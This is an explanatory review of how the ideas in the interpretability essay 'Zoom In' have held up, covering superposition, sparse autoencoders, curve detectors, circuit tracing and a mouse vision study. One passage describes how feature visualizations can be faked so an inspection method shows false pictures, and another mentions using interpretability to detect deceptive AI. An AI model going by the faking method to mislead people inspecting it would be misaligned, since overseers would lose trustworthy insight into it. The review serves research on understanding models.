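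MAIA, an AI alignment group at MIT, has different aims. Its *Week 6* covers both interpretability and methods for testing AI systems. Participants learn what researchers can find out with linear probes and with attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. They should also be able to make the best case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI. The recommended and further readings include a later essay by Olah and several papers on features in language models, but not "Zoom In" or the 2021 transformer paper. This seems a reasonable choice for people who need to judge current claims about AI safety, but it wouldn't prepare anyone to reverse-engineer a model.

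No course survey or study seems to compare people who started with "Zoom In" to people who started with transformers or code. Northeastern University invited its students to join a study of the course's learning outcomes, but the course page lists no results. Even good results would not show which starting point is better, since the course assigns neither of the two papers.

Nanda offers some indirect evidence for learning by doing. He says that people entirely new to the field often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months of joining his mentoring program. But they have to apply for a place, and they meet with an experienced researcher every week, so their success is weak evidence of what a person working alone should read or do first.

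## How the essay's claims and its research programme have held up

In "Zoom In", Olah and colleagues defined a feature as a direction in a layer and expected that direction to usually be a single neuron. This expectation has held up poorly in language models. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues, including Olah, wrote that in large language models "it actually seems rare for neurons to correspond to clean features."

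### Superposition in a very small network

In 2020, Olah and colleagues had inferred superposition from a car feature that spread into dog neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* studies it in networks small enough to understand fully. Each network has to squeeze a list of features *x* into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Each column of *W* is the direction that stores one feature. In one experiment, five features of differing importance had to share two dimensions, and the researchers varied how often each feature was absent. When features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

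To see why rarity matters, suppose features A and B share one dimension, with A stored as +1 and B as −1. If only A is present, the shared value *h* is 1. The network reads 1 for A and −1 for B, and ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both readings are correct. If A and B are both present, they cancel and the network can recover neither. But if each is independently absent 80% of the time, this happens in only 4% of cases.

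In the pentagon, neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also appears as cos 72°, or about 0.31, in each of its two neighbors. Adding a constant of −0.31 would remove these false signals but also reduce the true one to 0.69.

Superposition, which Olah and colleagues had suspected, does happen in toy networks trained on sparse data. These networks can also compute with features stored this way, for example by taking their absolute values. However, "Toy Models of Superposition" calls it "very unclear" how much carries over to real networks.

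"Zoom In" had hoped for two ways out. One was to train networks without polysemantic neurons. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), this has proved hard and may be impractical without orders of magnitude more computing power. The other was to "unfold" a trained network into pure features, which is roughly what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to do. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by how active that feature is:

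$$x \approx \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

There are usually many more features than neurons. In its basic form, training minimizes

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first part penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, so the SAE learns to represent each input with only a few features. No one specifies the features in advance, so a person still has to work out what each one responds to, much as the Circuits team did for neurons.

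### The curve detectors, revisited

InceptionV1 is well suited to testing this method because researchers already knew so much about its curve neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the network's first five layers. The SAE for mixed3b covered only the branch where curve neurons are concentrated and had about 768 features, eight times the number of neurons in that branch. Gorton then repeated the thread's experiment with synthetic curves.

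Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in between, for which the Circuits team had found no dedicated neuron. Gorton also looked at a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE. When she raised the penalty λ, the third feature got weaker and the other two got stronger, as you'd expect if she was right.

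Gorton calls the paper a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic survey. She had assumed that features would mostly stay inside one branch, but later experiments on the whole layer showed that many spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the curve branch. Curve detectors were still among the most concentrated features, which fits what the thread reported.

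Two years later, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) questioned whether each of these curve features should count as a separate feature. In *Structuring Sparsity*, they argue that the neurons and Gorton's SAE features are all fragments of one curved structure, or manifold. Most of the group works at Goodfire, a company that researches interpretability and sells tools for it. The group also includes Cammarata, the first author of the original curve articles.

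As a simplified example, suppose the layer represents a curve's orientation θ as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ). A neuron that responds most strongly to 40 degrees could take the input cos(θ − 40°) and subtract 0.8, so it would fire only within about 37 degrees of that angle. Ten such neurons, tuned to different angles, would look like ten separate detectors even though they all get their input from the same circle.

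To look for such structures, Fel and colleagues grouped directions into blocks and limited how many blocks could be active at once, but let an active block combine its directions freely. A single block stayed active for curves at every orientation. They gave it 16 dimensions and analyzed how its output changed as a curve turned. A pattern that repeats every 360 degrees accounted for 59% of the variance, one that repeats every 180 degrees for 18%, and one that repeats every 120 degrees for 12%. The 180-degree pattern explains an observation from the thread that some families of curve neurons respond the same way after half a turn.

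The evidence that the ten neurons in "Zoom In" respond to curves is unaffected, but the idea that each one is a fundamental unit of the network looks doubtful. On artificial data, the block method recovered 93–97% of the variance of each hidden structure, while an SAE recovered about 53%. But the researchers had built that data to fit the assumption behind their method. Their result on DINOv3, a recent image model, is more informative. Blocks described its activations in fewer bits than single directions did, and the average block used only two to four dimensions even when it had 16 available.

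SAEs may also have found more of this structure than the word "fragments" suggests. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines when and how an SAE captures a curved structure. Fel, Kowal and Byun say in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, a later summary of the work on blocks, that SAEs don't so much lose the geometry as spread it over many redundant features, which researchers then have to regroup. A newcomer should therefore treat "feature" as an unsettled term. *Toy Models of Superposition* considers three definitions and doesn't firmly commit to any.

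### Can you trust the pictures?

Much of what "Zoom In" reports about neurons relies on feature visualization. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested how reliable the method is.

They first showed that someone with access to a network can fake its feature visualizations. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that detects whether the input is a natural photograph or an image from the visualization process, which is easy because the process starts from noise. A unit that responds to feathers in photographs could then produce a visualization of a donut or the Mona Lisa. When they did this to the whole last layer, accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different method, in another network, made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture with no change in accuracy.

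The second test by Geirhos and colleagues matters more here, because nobody had tampered with the InceptionV1 that the Circuits team studied. They made a visualization for each class in the network's last layer, where each unit stands for a known class such as "airplane". They then fed these images back into the network and compared the activations to those from real photographs. A score of 1 means the activations were as similar as those from two photographs of the same class, and 0 means they were as similar as those from photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored around 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, so the network processes an image that strongly activates the airplane unit rather differently from a photograph of an airplane.

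They also proved a limit on how much can be learned about an unknown function from its extremes. Suppose you know that a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 100, and you have the images that produce each extreme. If you guess 50 for any new image, you'll never be off by more than 50. Without strong extra knowledge about the unit, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller maximum error.

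This is a worst-case result, and real neurons may behave much better. The experiment also covers last-layer units, not curve detectors, for which the thread has six other kinds of evidence. The result weakens the case for the dog-head neuron more. "Zoom In" describes visualization and dataset photographs together as "already quite a strong argument" about what such a neuron detects, and a reader today should give that combination less weight. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualization for exploring hypotheses, not confirming them. They agree with Olah that researchers should combine it with dataset examples, but warn that those can be manipulated too.

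### Circuits in language models

The claim about circuits has survived in a changed form. In a language model, looking at the weights between neurons seldom reveals a circuit, because few neurons have a clear meaning and the MLP layers are nonlinear. A reader of "Zoom In" would expect this method to work.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this by training a "cross-layer transcoder", a relative of the SAE, to imitate the model's MLP layers using sparse features that people can interpret more easily. The transcoder uses the input to the MLP at each layer to predict the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The researchers then swap it in for the real MLPs, give the resulting "replacement model" a prompt, and produce an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced which others and the final answer. They developed the method on an 18-layer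 language model.

The substitute is imperfect, so researchers correct it for each prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, which uses the transcoder's predictions unchanged, from a local one, which adds back the transcoder's error. If the real MLP outputs 10 along some direction and the transcoder predicts 8, the local model adds the missing 2. The local model's output then matches the original model's on that prompt, but those 2 units remain unexplained in the graph.

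Attention is another gap. The transcoder replaces only the MLP layers, so its features don't explain why an attention head attends to one word rather than another. In the induction head, attending to the right word was half of the mechanism.

The substitute can also get the right answer through a different computation from the original model's. Because a cross-layer transcoder can write directly to every later layer, it can turn a multi-step calculation into a sum of one-step shortcuts. This happens in a toy model whose true circuit is known, and the usual sparsity penalties can encourage it. Some early evidence suggests a similar problem in real language models, where transcoders of different designs sometimes yield very different circuits for the same behavior.

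These weaknesses make the handmade curve circuit look stronger in hindsight, because Olah tested his explanation by building the circuit it described. An attribution graph can be used to study behavior that the thread's approach couldn't reach, but it's a hypothesis about one prompt that researchers still have to test by changing the original model.

Some of the newest circuit work also uses units other than single directions. In May 2026, Goodfire researchers described an addition module in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers. When numbers are represented as angles on a circle, a model can add two of them by rotating one angle by the other. The module is still a circuit in the essay's sense, an understandable calculation that connects meaningful parts, though the parts are circles instead of neurons.

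### High-low frequency detectors in mice

"Zoom In" had only anecdotal evidence for universality, but it said that there would be "extremely strong evidence" if an artificial network predicted a feature that nobody knew of in brains and biologists then found it. Curve detectors couldn't provide this evidence because researchers had already found them in animals, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* points out. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

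Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues found something close in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Overnight, they trained a neural network to predict each neuron's responses, then used it to design the image that should excite a neuron most and 20 others that should excite it nearly as much while looking as different from one another as possible. The next day they showed the mice these images and recorded the same neurons. In the main test, on 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced about 75% of the response to the best one, against a predicted 85%.

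For many neurons, the 20 images differed in only one part. These neurons responded when one side of their patch of the visual field contained a fixed pattern and the other contained almost any piece of a particular texture. Images built this way drove the neurons 86% as well as the original varied images, compared with 31% for images made of texture alone. About 77% of the neurons responded best to finer detail on the textured side than on the fixed side.

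Ding and colleagues then used their predictive network to investigate what the neurons' preferences might be for. They took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with different striped patterns. Of 1,200 randomly chosen model neurons, 99.1% preferred an image with a boundary. For 39.2%, that boundary was one where only the fineness of the stripes changed. Andreas Tolias, who co-wrote the study, said in a University of Göttingen press release that these are the signals needed to separate an object from its background. The Circuits team had proposed the same use for high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1.

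Ding and colleagues write that the mouse neurons' properties closely parallel those of high-low frequency detectors, which is impressive because "Zoom In" named the candidate in advance. It isn't a clean confirmation, because they didn't set out to test the essay's prediction, and they draw the parallel in their discussion without measuring the two kinds of neuron side by side. The tolerance for shifted texture is central to their finding but isn't part of the essay's description. The bird-outline results come from a neural network's predictions, not directly from mice. The two projects also have a personal link, as "Zoom In" thanks Sophia Sanborn, one of the mouse study's authors, for her work on connections with neuroscience.

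It is still much better evidence than the essay had, at least for one feature of early vision. The stronger claim, that the same weights connect the same features in different systems, is untested here. The mouse study includes data on how neurons connect, but uses them to test whether later neurons tolerate more variation than the neurons that send them input.

Language models share other kinds of structure. Induction heads appear in models of many sizes, and Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* cites several groups' findings that language models represent numbers, days of the week and months as loops. This suggests that some structures recur because they exist in the world, as the cycle of months does. It doesn't follow that two models will contain matching neurons, or that anyone could compile the periodic table of features that "Zoom In" suggested.

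The definition of a feature can also make universality look stronger than it is. *Toy Models of Superposition* uses a working definition of a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to. If something has to recur reliably to count as a feature, then features will be universal by definition. The paper acknowledges that its definition is slightly circular.

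### Is complete reverse engineering doomed?

Olah and colleagues hoped that circuits would eventually explain a whole model's behavior. In 2025, Nanda called complete reverse engineering "basically doomed". He has turned to what he calls pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers start from a concrete problem, use whatever method suits it, and measure their progress. On this view, a partial understanding of a model can be useful on its own.

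Goodfire's researchers still pursue the larger aim. Their May 2026 essay amounts to a reply to Nanda's verdict, though it doesn't address the verdict directly. They call understanding the insides of neural networks "more than just possible" and the greatest scientific challenge of today. They think the popular tools fall short because they are built to find straight lines in a space full of curves.

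One of their examples is a small network that predicts the next image of a car in a valley. The network stores the car's position along a curve in its activations. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the predicted car rolled smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved them in a straight line between two positions, the picture became garbled or the car jumped elsewhere. In another example, a language model arranges words by how closely their endings rhyme. An SAE splits this arrangement into 23 features with labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", and a person reading the labels one by one would probably never guess that they concerned rhyme.

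These are good reasons to think researchers have been using the wrong units, but they aren't much evidence that a whole large model can be understood. The car network is tiny, and the rhyming words are one structure among a huge number. Goodfire argues that if people fully understood a model's representations and computations, they would know exactly when it will fail. Nanda could accept that and still doubt that anyone will understand a model that fully. Even a nearly complete account might not be enough, since the missing few percent could include the behavior people most need to know about.

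Goodfire also expects AI research agents to collect the necessary facts at a scale that people can't. In 2020, "Zoom In" instead imagined people spending thousands of hours on the neurons of one modest image network. Agents could greatly reduce the human labor required. They would help less if large models consist mostly of small special cases, with no description short enough for a person to follow.
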